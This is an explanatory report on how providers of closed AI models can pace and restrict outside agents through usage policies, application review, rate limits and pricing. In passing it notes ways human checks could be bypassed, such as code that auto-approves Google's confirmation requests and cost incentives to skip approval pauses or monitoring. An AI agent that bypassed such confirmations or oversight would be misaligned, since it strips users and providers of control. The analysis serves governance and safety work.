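# How providers of closed AI models can restrict the agents that outsiders build on them

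## How an outsider's agent runs on a provider's model

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses actions, software carries them out, and the results go back to the model, over many steps. Examples include coding assistants that edit files and run tests, and programs that fill in web forms or sort a company's email. Many companies that sell agents rent a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another provider instead of training their own. The provider keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on servers it controls, which makes it a closed model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without asking permission. The builder (the outside person or company that makes the agent) reaches a closed model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another and get answers back.

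Every request to a closed model passes through servers that the provider or its partners run, so the provider can attach conditions to the service, slow it or stop it. The provider may be able to use these powers to slow builders who give a model abilities that its developer never tested, but this depends first on which steps of an agent's work run on the provider's side and which on the builder's.

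### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks an outside company's coding agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the code. The programmer is talking to a harness, the software around the model that runs the agent's loop, holds its memory and executes its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces the same request through Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness. An outsider's harness does the same jobs, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop for anyone building an agent.

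The harness first assembles the context. Codex gathers a set of general instructions and a list of tools, then a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, then any standing instructions from the user, then the current folder, and finally the programmer's sentence. Each entry in the tool list gives the tool's name, a line on what it does, and the arguments it takes. The harness sends all this to the provider in one message, with a credential that identifies an account.

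On the provider's servers, software arranges the pieces into a prompt, adds its own system message, and cuts the text into tokens, the units (usually parts of words) in which providers measure and bill use. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call. In Bolin's example, the first output includes a call to the shell tool with a command that prints the README. Nothing has happened on the programmer's machine yet, because, as Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness reads the call, runs the command locally, and sends the printed text back along with everything that came before. More calls follow, including one that edits the file, until the model returns an ordinary message saying that the diagram is in place.

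Agents use models heavily because the harness resends the history at every step. If each step adds *k* tokens, the *n*th request carries about *nk* tokens, and *n* requests together carry about *kn*²/2. After a hundred steps of 1,000 tokens each, the history is 100,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent about five million. Bolin explains that OpenAI reuses earlier computation when the start of the prompt has not changed, so the work of running the model grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation. When the history nears the maximum the model can take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

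Anthropic does, however, run a few tools on its own servers: web search, web page retrieval and a code sandbox. The model can go through several rounds of searching there before the builder's program receives a response. If it reaches a cap on the number of rounds, the loop stops, and the builder's program must send the conversation back to continue. With these tools, the provider knows exactly what ran. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that builders define and run themselves.

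### What the provider can and cannot see

The provider receives the prompt, the tool definitions and the results that the harness returns, and it knows which account sent them and who pays. It can get a fair idea of what the agent is for from the tool definitions, which might include functions for placing trades or controlling laboratory equipment.

A tool definition is only a description, though, and the result is whatever text the builder's software sends back. Anthropic never receives the code behind a builder's tool. A function described as making test payments could move real money, or the reverse.

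Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how little a provider can see of what outsiders' agents do. The company used its model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls sampled from its public API. Some calls ordered financial trades, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were executed. Others looked like data theft, though the company believed that many of these came from safety tests. It also could not reliably group API requests into sessions, so it judged each call in isolation. Requests can be hard to group even when a harness resends its history each time, because the harness may shorten that history or split a job among several agents with separate conversations. Anthropic therefore had to infer from the text around each call that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and a person might also review the work later without the company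 seeing it. With Claude Code, its own coding agent, the company could follow whole sessions.

End users are even harder to identify. If a builder serves ten thousand customers through one key, the provider sees one customer unless the builder sends something to distinguish them. The provider also sees only the requests that reach its own servers. A harness can have one company's model write a plan and another's carry it out, and the text of the plan may not show where it came from. Providers look for patterns in traffic to make up for some of this missing information, but these limits help explain how they assign responsibility. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems, which puts the duty on the party best able to monitor the agents.

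### Four routes to the same model

The simplest route is a direct API key. The builder accepts the provider's terms, pays by the token, and sends requests under its own account. The provider therefore has a contract with the builder and logs of its requests, though it may not keep the logs for long. OpenAI offers some customers "zero data retention", under which it does not store their data. Bolin gives this as one reason Codex resends the full history instead of relying on a copy stored by OpenAI.

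A subscription is a flat-rate monthly plan meant for the provider's own apps. Some outside harnesses have used a subscriber's login to send requests that would otherwise be billed by the token. In that case, the contract is between the provider and the subscriber, and the provider has the logs, but the builder has no contract with either. Anthropic forbids services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is sending them.

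A builder that uses a model through a cloud reseller, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Azure, typically has its account and contract with the cloud company and pays its bills there. The cloud company is usually the first party able to log a request, and how much of that record reaches the model's developer depends on the service and on the terms between the two companies. Anthropic's policy also binds customers who come through cloud providers and authorised resellers, along with the end users of their products. The rules can therefore cover use that the developer cannot see, and a builder that loses a direct account may try the cloud route instead.

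In the last route, users paste their own API keys into the outsider's product. Each user then has a contract with the provider, which receives the requests under that user's account, and the product's maker has no contract for that traffic. For example, OpenAI intends to end managed access to its models for Cursor, a popular coding tool, on 12 November 2026, after SpaceX, which also controls the rival Grok models, bought the company. Developers will still be able to use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own keys. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, suggests that these direct contracts could make it easier for OpenAI to tell who is doing what and to enforce its terms. That seems right for a single misbehaving user. It is less clear for the product as a whole, because its traffic now arrives under many separate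 accounts and OpenAI cannot slow or stop it by acting on a single account.

### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued on safety grounds for serving a model instead of releasing it. Under structured access, the developer uses technical and often bureaucratic means to control how users interact with an AI system. Some controls limit how people use the system, and others stop them from getting round those limits by altering the system or building a copy.

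A trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Developers who worry about misuse can hold back part of the information, but Shevlane doubts that this works, because people will know either too little to run the model at all or enough to run it for any purpose, good or bad. Microsoft researchers met this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code that it needed to produce text, so it was useless to anyone who didn't find substitute code online and fully usable by anyone who did. Developers also cannot take back weights once they are out, or keep recipients from passing them on. A company that keeps the weights and sells only the model's answers can vet its customers, set quotas, monitor requests, change the rules later, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

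Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that approved outside developers could build on. Applications at the time tended to narrow what the model did. For example, a developer might put each question into a template that led GPT-3 to answer only questions about mathematics, and OpenAI could in theory notice from the prompts if the chatbot became more open-ended than the developer had promised. An agent harness instead widens what the model can do, and much of this happens in code that the provider never receives. Shevlane's argument about keeping the weights safe and being able to withdraw service still applies fully to agents, but the argument about monitoring use is weaker than it was for a mathematics chatbot.

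Critics object that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, which also have a commercial interest in who gets access to what. Shevlane accepts the worry and replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. Shevlane also argues that publishing the weights does not distribute this kind of power, because each user can then use the technology but has no say in how others use it. Outside rules would require institutions with the authority to set them. Without such institutions, the provider decides alone and could cut off a competitor by the same means it uses to cut off a dangerous agent.

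### Why anyone would want to slow an agent down

Pacing means slowing the arrival or spread of a new kind of agent so that testing and safeguards can keep up. It is needed because what builders ship differs from what providers test. A provider tests its model before release, sometimes inside a harness of its own. A builder can then add months-long memory, a payment account, logins to email and shops, or a schedule that runs the agent overnight unsupervised. These additions don't require a new model, so they don't necessarily prompt the provider to test again.

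In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They argue that the behaviour that matters for safety emerges from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the model's capabilities, and they found that few developers publish tests of the complete agent. The *Further Details* page on the project's website puts 13 of the agents at frontier levels of autonomy and names four that disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models. Outside builders may have run unpublished tests, but nobody else can check them.

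Some evidence also suggests that agents could change faster than models do. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it stopped, and the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits and changes to the product drove part of it. Anthropic concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. A builder with a new harness could quickly give them more.

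The same study contains the best argument against pacing all agents. Most actions on the API carried little risk, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Slowing everything would mostly delay harmless work, so the case for pacing depends on the rare high-risk deployments. In Anthropic's sample, these included agents that moved containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories or traded cryptocurrency on their own, though some of the riskiest-looking activity was probably simulated.

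Providers can do the slowing only if builders depend on them, and at the end of 2025 most did. Staufer and colleagues report that nearly all of the 30 agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and that only the frontier companies themselves and Chinese developers ran their own models. The 30 include the providers' own products, so the figure overstates how many outsiders relied on those models. The Index also leaves out coding-only tools such as GitHub Copilot, which is a large omission because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Nine of the agents, all business platforms, let customers choose among models from different providers, whereas HubSpot's Breeze agents supported only OpenAI's. If OpenAI withdrew its models, HubSpot would have to rebuild its product, while customers of the other platforms could switch to another provider's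 model.

A provider has five levers, or ways to restrict what builders do with its model. Usage rules set out what builders may do, and a provider can review an application against them before launch. Rate limits, quotas and prices hold down the number of requests and tokens an account uses, and so how many agents it can run and for how long. A provider can withhold a feature or a whole model from general sale, sometimes with verified access for customers it approves. Detection means searching the provider's traffic for signs of forbidden use. Access revocation suspends or ends a customer's use of the model.

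## Usage policies and the review of applications before launch

Usage policies are probably the easiest of the five levers to use, because a provider only has to publish a new text. Anthropic and OpenAI both published revised policies in October 2026, which apply from 12 and 20 November respectively. Both policies deal with agents more directly than the versions they replace, but they set few limits on how independently an agent may work.

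### How a policy reaches a builder's customers

A builder agrees to the provider's usage policy when it opens an account. Anthropic's policy also binds the builder's own customers, but in practice the provider mostly enforces it through the builder. If someone uses a builder's writing assistant to produce phishing emails, the requests arrive under the builder's key. The provider can slow or close the builder's account, but that would also disrupt service for every other customer of the product. The builder therefore has good reason to copy the provider's prohibitions into its own terms, look for violations and remove offenders itself. According to OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company gives developers moderation tools and guidance to help them support their end users.

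If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer, throttle or limit the customer's use, or suspend or terminate access. The policy does not require it to prove the violation or try milder measures first. A request that an automatic safeguard blocks does not by itself count as a violation. OpenAI's customers can also lose access, and they can appeal. Both companies can relax the rules for particular customers, Anthropic for some government bodies and OpenAI for partners it approves case by case.

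### Anthropic's rules for high-risk work

The first part of Anthropic's policy is a list of prohibitions that apply to every user. A builder may not use Claude to develop weapons, run networks of fake accounts, or make or suggest decisions about whom the police should investigate or arrest. Most of these prohibitions name a harm and apply whether a person or an agent does the work. For example, the policy forbids searching for weaknesses in a computer system without its owner's authorisation, but allows an authorised search however much of it the agent does unsupervised.

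The second part, on high-risk uses, restricts agents in eleven areas, including medical treatment, credit, housing, hiring and immigration status. A qualified person with the authority to change a model's recommendation must meaningfully review it before it goes to an individual as advice or takes effect as a decision. The individual must also be told that AI helped to produce it. An agent can therefore read a thousand job applications, but it cannot reject an applicant until someone with the right training or experience has reviewed its recommendation. Anthropic waives the review for a few outcomes wholly favourable to the person concerned, where the law permits. For instance, an agent may pay an insurance claim in full without review, but it may not reduce or refuse one.

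Several kinds of work fall outside these requirements, including internal research and drafting, the application of a fixed formula that leaves the model no judgement, and business operations that neither advise nor decide about a specific individual. A company therefore appears to need no reviewer for an agent that trades the company's own money all night, but it does need one for an agent that recommends particular shares to a saver.

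Anthropic has changed the scope of its high-risk rules more than once. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) limited them to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. The rules now depend on whether the model advises or decides about an individual, so they seem to cover a firm that sells CV-screening software to employers. They became looser in another respect. The previous policy treated the automatic publication of news content as high-risk, but Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* points out that publishing is not among the new policy's eleven areas.

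The 2026 revision also added rules for machinery. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, describes them as controls for when Claude is "used to autonomously take physical actions". They cover hardware that acts on a model's output without human approval and could hurt someone, such as vehicles in shared spaces, industrial presses, surgical devices and equipment that handles hazardous chemicals. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Any limits on speed, force, temperature or dose must be built into the equipment or a separate controller, where the model's output cannot override them.

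These rules would apply to the laboratory agents that Anthropic found moving containers of reactive chemicals, if those agents were real. The rule about lost connections also makes it safer for Anthropic to cut off a customer, since a machine that complies would stop or hold still when it lost the service. But the rules don't require anyone to approve the machine's individual movements. Anthropic accepts that the agent will act alone and tries to limit the damage.

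The policy ends with further guidelines, including one for agents. Agents that communicate directly with outside users must disclose that they are AI. Before the revision, the agent clause did little more than tell customers that agentic uses "must still comply" with the policy and refer them to a page of examples. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, preserves this wording from May 2026. The new clause adds that users are responsible for their agents' actions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic prohíbe el maltrato a Claude* (2026), Anthropic gave several reasons for the revision, including the need for clearer examples of how its rules apply to tasks that Claude carries out autonomously.

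### How OpenAI's and Google's terms compare

All three providers require some human involvement in consequential decisions, but their requirements differ. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* banned the automation of "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". In the new version, OpenAI replaced "decisions" with "actions" and explained that these include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. The change matters for agents because a builder whose agent filed court papers or moved a client's savings could previously have argued that the agent decided nothing and only carried out instructions. Anthropic still exempts an agent that carries out a decision a person has already made, but it specifies who must review decisions and what authority they need, while OpenAI requires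 only "human review".

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has weaker wording. It forbids automated decisions without human supervision in areas such as employment and healthcare, but only where they have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights". Supervision could also mean that someone watches a dashboard and never looks at individual cases.

Google has the most specific rule about confirmation. Under its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), builders of agents "will not automatically bypass any requests for human confirmation". *Computer use*, Google's guide for developers, explains that these requests come from an internal safety system. The builder's program sends the model a screenshot, and the model proposes a click or a keystroke. The safety system may label the proposal as allowed, as needing confirmation, or as blocked. The builder's own code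 receives the label with the proposal and is supposed to ask the user or halt.

Builders can turn off some of Google's safety policies for this tool. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, records a warning added in June that turning them off does not guarantee that confirmation requests will stop, and that the builder's application must still handle them. But a builder could break the rule with a line of code that always answers yes. Google would receive the next screenshot and have no direct way of knowing whether a person had approved the click. Anthropic and OpenAI have general bans on circumventing their safeguards, but neither company's usage policy has a clause on confirmation requests.

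The providers also differ on physical machines. Google prohibits the use of its robotics models for safety-critical work in settings such as healthcare and transport, whereas Anthropic allows machines to act if the builder installs the required controls. Google also gives non-binding advice on agents that operate a computer. In a copy of its documentation that Tech Dev Notes (2026) saved in June, Google recommends that builders closely supervise important tasks and avoid using the tool for critical decisions or for actions where serious errors couldn't be corrected.

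In *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), OpenAI tells users of its own agent not to automate stock trading or other investment transactions. Its general policy, which outside builders must follow, contains no such ban. It allows automated financial activity, with human review where the stakes are high.

### Which rules could slow an agent down

Suppose a builder gives an agent that buys parts for a factory a payment account, several months of memory, and permission to work through the night and start extra copies of itself when orders pile up. The developer of the underlying model never tested this combination. Anthropic's review rule would not apply, because the agent does not give advice or make decisions about an individual. OpenAI's would apply only if a purchase materially affected someone's rights, safety or similar interests. Google would hold the builder solely responsible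 for supervising the agent and would expect it to respect any confirmation requests. None of the three usage policies limits an agent's running time, number of copies, memory or spending power, and none requires the builder to test the finished agent.

The clauses that limit autonomy apply at particular moments, such as before a decision about a person takes effect or when the safety system flags a click. They could slow the spread of agents that reject tenants or adjust drug doses, because each case needs a qualified person's time. They have no effect on agents that are new because of their memory, persistence or ability to coordinate with other agents.

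The rest of the rules forbid harmful ends. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, the page of examples that the old agent clause referred to, lists 20 prohibited uses of agents, including mass surveillance, phishing, click farming and installing malware. A few depend on permission, such as making unauthorised payments or using another person's stored login details without authorisation. These stop an agent from exceeding what people have agreed to, but they don't restrict what a builder may authorise it to do. Anthropic published the page in 2025 in response to risks such as scaled abuse and cyberattacks, so its focus on misuse is understandable, but it offers little guidance to a well-meaning builder who gives an agent an untested power.

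There is a reasonable case for writing rules this way, since a rule against fraud is easier to understand and apply than a rule against too much autonomy, and it doesn't go out of date when agents improve. But such a rule gives the provider no grounds to object until the builder intends harm or the agent causes it.

For cases that its listed rules miss, OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else". It could use this clause against a dangerous agent that had broken no specific rule, but it would first have to learn that the agent existed. OpenAI requires advance approval for only a few uses: national security, law enforcement and intelligence work, and services that give third parties direct access to its models. Google says that applications with looser safety settings may need its approval.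 It has, however, loosened its terms on resale. An earlier version of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* barred customers from using Gemini to power another API, but the March 2026 version has no such clause.

### When OpenAI reviewed applications first

OpenAI once normally required developers to get approval before launching a product. After it opened its GPT-3 API in 2020, developers had to join a waitlist before they could experiment with the model, and then submit any product they wanted to release for review. The changelog at the end of OpenAI's current policy shows how the rules grew. A February 2021 entry clarifies that OpenAI did not permit generators of tweets or Instagram posts. By late 2021, the rules distinguished uses that OpenAI almost always approved from those it disallowed, and set detailed requirements for some applications case by case.

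OpenAI also restricted open-ended chatbots, which would talk about anything a user wanted. This rule limited a kind of product regardless of its purpose, so it comes closer to pacing than most current rules do. A reviewer can test a bot that answers questions about train times and get a fair idea of what it will do. An open-ended bot is harder to review because much depends on what each user types after the review. General-purpose agents are hard to review for the same reason, and they can also act on what users type.

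One test of these limits was Project December, a website built by the independent game designer Jason Rohrer, where people could describe a character and chat with a simulation of it. One man used it to imitate his dead fiancée, and a newspaper article about him made the site widely known in the summer of 2021. In September, The Register, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had told Rohrer to stop users from creating their own bots, add a content filter and install automatic monitoring. He refused, and OpenAI ended his access to GPT-3. The site continued with other models.

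OpenAI's critics could say the company was overruling adults about whom they may talk to, and its defenders could reply that a simulation of a dead partner might harm someone in grief. The case is a limited precedent for pacing, because OpenAI stepped in when the site was already popular, and the product stayed online without GPT-3.

The waitlist ended on 18 November 2021. OpenAI (2021) said progress on safeguards had made this possible, citing models that followed instructions better, more truthful question-answering and a free content filter. Demand had also grown. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* cites company figures from March 2021, when tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 apps. IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI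 would keep reviewing individual projects.

The review continued for almost another year. In October 2022 OpenAI told developers that they no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application, provided they followed its policies. On 9 November it stopped requiring them to register applications and said it would monitor for violations by automated and manual methods instead. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot of its own. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (February 2023) describe the system that replaced the review. If OpenAI found that a product broke the rules, it might ask the developer to make changes, and it might suspend or close the account after repeated or serious violations.

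OpenAI's reasons made sense for the products of the time. Most GPT-3 applications produced text, which a filter can check while the product is running. Much of an agent's risk comes from its tools and permissions, which a content filter does not assess. A reviewer could ask about them before launch, when changes are still easy to make. But the reviewer would have to rely on the builder's description, and the builder could connect a new tool the day after approval. A review could therefore slow a product's first release more reliably than later changes.

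### Duties proposed for agents

In December 2023, about a year after the review ended, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which lists duties designed for agents. They divide responsibility among the model's developer, the "system deployer" (the builder, in most of the cases considered here) and the user. They suggest seven practices as material for future standards, but do not consider them sufficient on their own. The table compares each practice with the nearest rule in the three companies' usage policies and Google's API terms.

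| Practice | Nearest binding rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test whether the agent suits its task | Google leaves this judgement to the builder; no provider demands test results |
| Restrict the agent's actions and require approval for the most serious | All three require human review or supervision of some decisions; Google also bans automatic confirmation |
| Give the agent cautious default behaviour | None for builders in general |
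| Show users the agent's reasoning and a record of its actions | None; Anthropic requires agents only to disclose that they are AI |
| Monitor the agent with a second AI system | None |
| Make the agent's actions traceable to someone | Builders answer for their agents, but need not give each agent an identifier |
| Keep the ability to interrupt the agent | Anthropic requires it for hazardous equipment only |

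Providers have written human approval into binding terms more than any other practice, though it predates this paper. OpenAI's policy of February 2023 already forbade tailored legal or financial advice unless a qualified person had reviewed the information. The rules now also cover some actions. Shavit and colleagues also explain why approval can fail. Users may not have enough context to understand what they are approving, and if an agent asks too often, they will approve requests quickly without considering them. Anthropic's requirement of "meaningful" review addresses this problem in principle, but its policy doesn't set a minimum review time or specify how anyone would check that a review was meaningful.

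Testing has made the least progress relative to its importance. Shavit and colleagues warn that small error rates compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Tests of single steps will therefore make the agent look far more reliable than it is. Shavit and colleagues see few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use. Usually only the builder can do that, because only the builder has the whole agent.

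One of their suggestions would work directly as a pacing rule. A builder can make agents "time out" periodically until a person reviews and reauthorises them, so that they don't run unsupervised for longer than anyone intended. A provider could write this into its terms and vary the interval according to how much testing the builder had done. None of the three providers has done so. Enforcement would be hard, because a provider can't easily measure how long an agent has been running if it can't reliably group API requests into sessions.

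If a builder uses the same model to monitor everything its agent writes, the cost of running the model may double. Shavit and colleagues expect competition to push builders to monitor less so that they can charge lower prices. A provider could prevent this among its own customers by requiring all of them to monitor, but that would make its model more expensive to build on than a rival's.

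## Rate limits, quotas and prices

A provider can limit how much an account uses a model without knowing anything about the agent behind it. Its servers count the requests and tokens from the account and refuse any over the limit. Unlike usage policies, which rely on builders to supervise their agents, these limits work without the builder's cooperation. However, the provider learns very little from the counts about what an agent is doing, since an agent that sorts email and an agent that trades cryptocurrency can use the same number of tokens.

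### How a rate limit works

A rate limit caps the requests or tokens that one account may use in a minute, a day or a week. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists caps on requests, input tokens (the text the harness sends) and output tokens (the text the model produces) per minute. An account that reaches any one of these caps must wait, even if it is well below the others. Some of Anthropic's models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, have their own caps, while others share one with related models. A builder can therefore use more in total by spreading its agents over models with separate caps.

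The allowance refills continuously. Each request uses some of it, and the server refuses requests when none is left. Anthropic may also enforce a limit over a shorter interval, so that 60 requests a minute becomes one a second.

A request that exceeds a rate limit returns an error, often with the number of seconds to wait. OpenAI's *Rate limits* explains that the company's official software libraries retry such requests automatically. A rate limit therefore usually delays an agent's next step without ending its run. A monthly spending cap is more severe. When an Anthropic customer reaches its cap, the API refuses further requests until the first day of the next month, unless the customer obtains a higher limit.

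Google limits requests per minute, input tokens per minute and requests per day for its Gemini API, and it also caps many accounts' spending in any ten-minute period. All three companies apply their limits to a whole organisation or project, so creating more keys within it doesn't raise a builder's limits. A product whose users bring their own keys has no overall limit, since each user has a separate one.

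Anthropic and OpenAI both say they set limits to prevent misuse, manage capacity and share it fairly among customers. OpenAI describes this misuse as a flood of requests meant to overload its service. OpenAI also advises builders to cap each user's usage, to consider manually reviewing users who exceed the cap, and to consider offering bulk processing and automated social media posting only to trusted customers. This advice comes closer to addressing what agents do, but builders can ignore it.

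### How an account moves up a tier

Each company sorts customers into tiers, and higher tiers have higher limits. The table shows the standard paid tiers in autumn 2026. The per-minute limits are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google shows its per-minute limits only inside a customer's account, so the table lists its spending limits instead.

| Tier | How an account qualifies | Monthly cap | Short-term limit |
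|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $5 of credit bought | $500 | 5,000 requests and 1 million tokens a minute |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 of credit bought | $5,000 | 10,000 requests and 4 million tokens a minute |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 of credit bought | $200,000 | 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens a minute |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 | 4,000 requests, 2 million input and 400,000 output tokens a minute |
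| Anthropic Build | Usage history and account standing | $1,000 | 10,000 requests, 5 million input and 1 million output tokens a minute |
| Anthropic Scale | Usage history and account standing | $200,000 | 13,000 requests, 10 million input and 2 million output tokens a minute |
| Google Tier 1 | Billing account linked | $250 | $10 in ten minutes |
| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since first payment | $2,000 | $50 in ten minutes |
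| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more | $200 in ten minutes |

OpenAI automatically moves builders to higher tiers as they buy credit. Anthropic may start new organisations in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which it says is part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. Those limits also rise automatically. Of the three, only Google publishes a waiting period, and in rare cases it refuses an upgrade after a review. But spending on any Google Cloud service counts towards its tiers, so an established cloud customer could qualify for Tier 3 before building an agent.

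None of the published conditions concerns what the customer's agents do or whether anyone has tested them. Google also announced lower spending requirements and faster tier upgrades in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. Customers who buy Gemini through Google's enterprise cloud service move up tiers according to their spending over the previous 30 days. An organisation in the third tier there gets priority for up to 10 million tokens a minute on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Google Cloud sets no separate cap on requests for each tier.

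OpenAI limits how quickly an account's traffic can grow. Once an account reaches a million input tokens a minute, the company advises it to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, and the API can refuse requests when traffic rises too quickly, even if the account is within its other limits. At that pace, an account would need a little over two hours to go from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute. The limit is meant to protect OpenAI's servers, but a provider could use the same mechanism over weeks to pace new agents, which would leave time to notice problems while few copies were running.

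Providers also set lower limits on some models. In Anthropic's Start tier, the Claude Fable 5 models share a limit of 500,000 input tokens a minute, a quarter of the Opus limit. They also cost two and a half times as much per token as Opus 5.5. Google also sets tighter limits on experimental and preview models. These lower limits slightly slow the spread of agents built on the newest models, though the reason for them could as easily be scarce computing capacity as caution.

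### The cost of a fifty-step run

Suppose an agent starts with a context of *c* tokens, which grows by *g* tokens at each step. The first request carries *c* tokens, the second *c* + *g*, the third *c* + 2*g*, and so on. Over *n* steps the harness sends

*nc* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2

input tokens. With a starting context of 10,000 tokens, growth of 2,000 tokens a step and 50 steps, this comes to 500,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.95 million. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, so the input costs $11.80.

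If the run takes 25 minutes, the agent uses an average of 118,000 input tokens a minute. A limit of 2 million tokens a minute would then allow 16 such agents at once, but only if the builder staggers their start times. Each agent sends much more towards the end of a run, about 214,000 tokens in the last minute, so if they all started together, only nine could finish without waiting.

Prompt caching, the reuse of earlier computation when the start of a prompt has not changed, greatly alters these figures. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that in a growing conversation, the first request writes its whole context to the cache, and each later request reads what earlier requests stored and writes only what is new. In the example, the agent writes 10,000 tokens at the first step and 2,000 at each of the other 49, for a total of 108,000. It reads the remaining 2,842,000 from the cache.

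| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens at the ordinary price ($4 per million) | 2,950,000 | 0 |
| Tokens written to the cache ($5 per million) | 0 | 108,000 |
| Tokens read from the cache ($0.20 per million) | 0 | 2,842,000 |
| Cost of input | $11.80 | $1.11 |
| Tokens that count towards Anthropic's input limit | 2,950,000 | 108,000 |
| Agents at once under 2 million input tokens a minute | 16 | 462 |

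The last two rows depend on Anthropic's rule that tokens read from the cache do not count towards the input limit for its current models. Caching therefore lets nearly thirty times as many agents run, as well as cutting the price by about nine-tenths. OpenAI says it estimates a request's tokens from the number of characters, or uses the builder's maximum output length if that is larger. If the whole context counts in this way, the Build tier's million tokens a minute would allow eight of these agents, and the Grow tier would allow 338.

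The builder would then reach other limits before the input limit. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 new tokens at each step, the run produces 25,000 output tokens, which cost another 50 cents at $20 per million. Each agent then uses 1,000 output tokens a minute, so the builder would reach the Start tier's output limit at 400 agents, and its $500 monthly cap even sooner. With caching, the whole run costs about $1.61, so $500 pays for 310 runs, or one agent working without a break for a little over five days. The Scale tier's $200,000 cap would pay for about 72 agents working all month.

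These savings depend on how well the builder has written the harness. The cache matches only identical text, so a harness that puts the current time at the top of every prompt gets no benefit, and one that changes its tool definitions halfway through a run has to store everything again. The cache also expires after five minutes without use by default, though a builder can pay more for one that lasts an hour. With the default cache, if the example agent waited more than five minutes for a person to approve its last step, storing the context again would cost 54 cents. This gives builders a slight financial reason to avoid the pauses for human approval that usage policies sometimes require.

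The choice of model affects the cost even more than caching does. Without caching, the input for the same run would cost $29.50 on Claude Fable 5.1 and about 46 cents on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model. A builder who finds Opus too expensive may therefore be able to switch to a cheaper model from the same provider, if it can do the job.

### What a limit constrains

Rate limits restrict how many agents a builder can run and how much work those agents can do, which helps with some dangers. A builder with a new account could not immediately run ten thousand agents that write phishing emails or probe websites for weaknesses. The factory purchasing agent described earlier, which starts copies of itself when orders pile up, would also eventually reach a limit.

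The same limits do not restrict what any one agent may do. The agent in the example makes two requests a minute, while Anthropic's Start tier allows 4,000. It could have access to a bank account, keep several months of memory or control a laboratory robot and still use only a tiny part of the allowance. To slow this agent, Anthropic would have to cut the input limit below about 4,300 tokens a minute, roughly 1/460 of the Start tier's limit for Opus 5.5. That would make the model almost useless to ordinary customers.

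Raising prices has a similar drawback. The example agent costs about $3.90 an hour with caching. If the provider charged ten times as much, many builders would stop using agents for routine work such as sorting email, but a builder whose agent traded currencies or searched for valuable software flaws might still pay. Higher prices would reduce the number of agents, but a larger share of those remaining could be doing risky work.

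Limits are more useful when combined with the other controls. A provider could set a low limit for every new agent and raise it once the builder supplied test results. The existing tiers work this way, except that builders qualify for higher limits through payments and a good account history instead of tests.

### Flat-rate plans and weekly caps

Subscriptions need a different kind of limit because the customer pays the same amount however much they use. A provider can offer a generous allowance at a low price only if most subscribers leave much of it unused. Subscribers who run agents can use far more of their allowance, because agents can work while their owners sleep.

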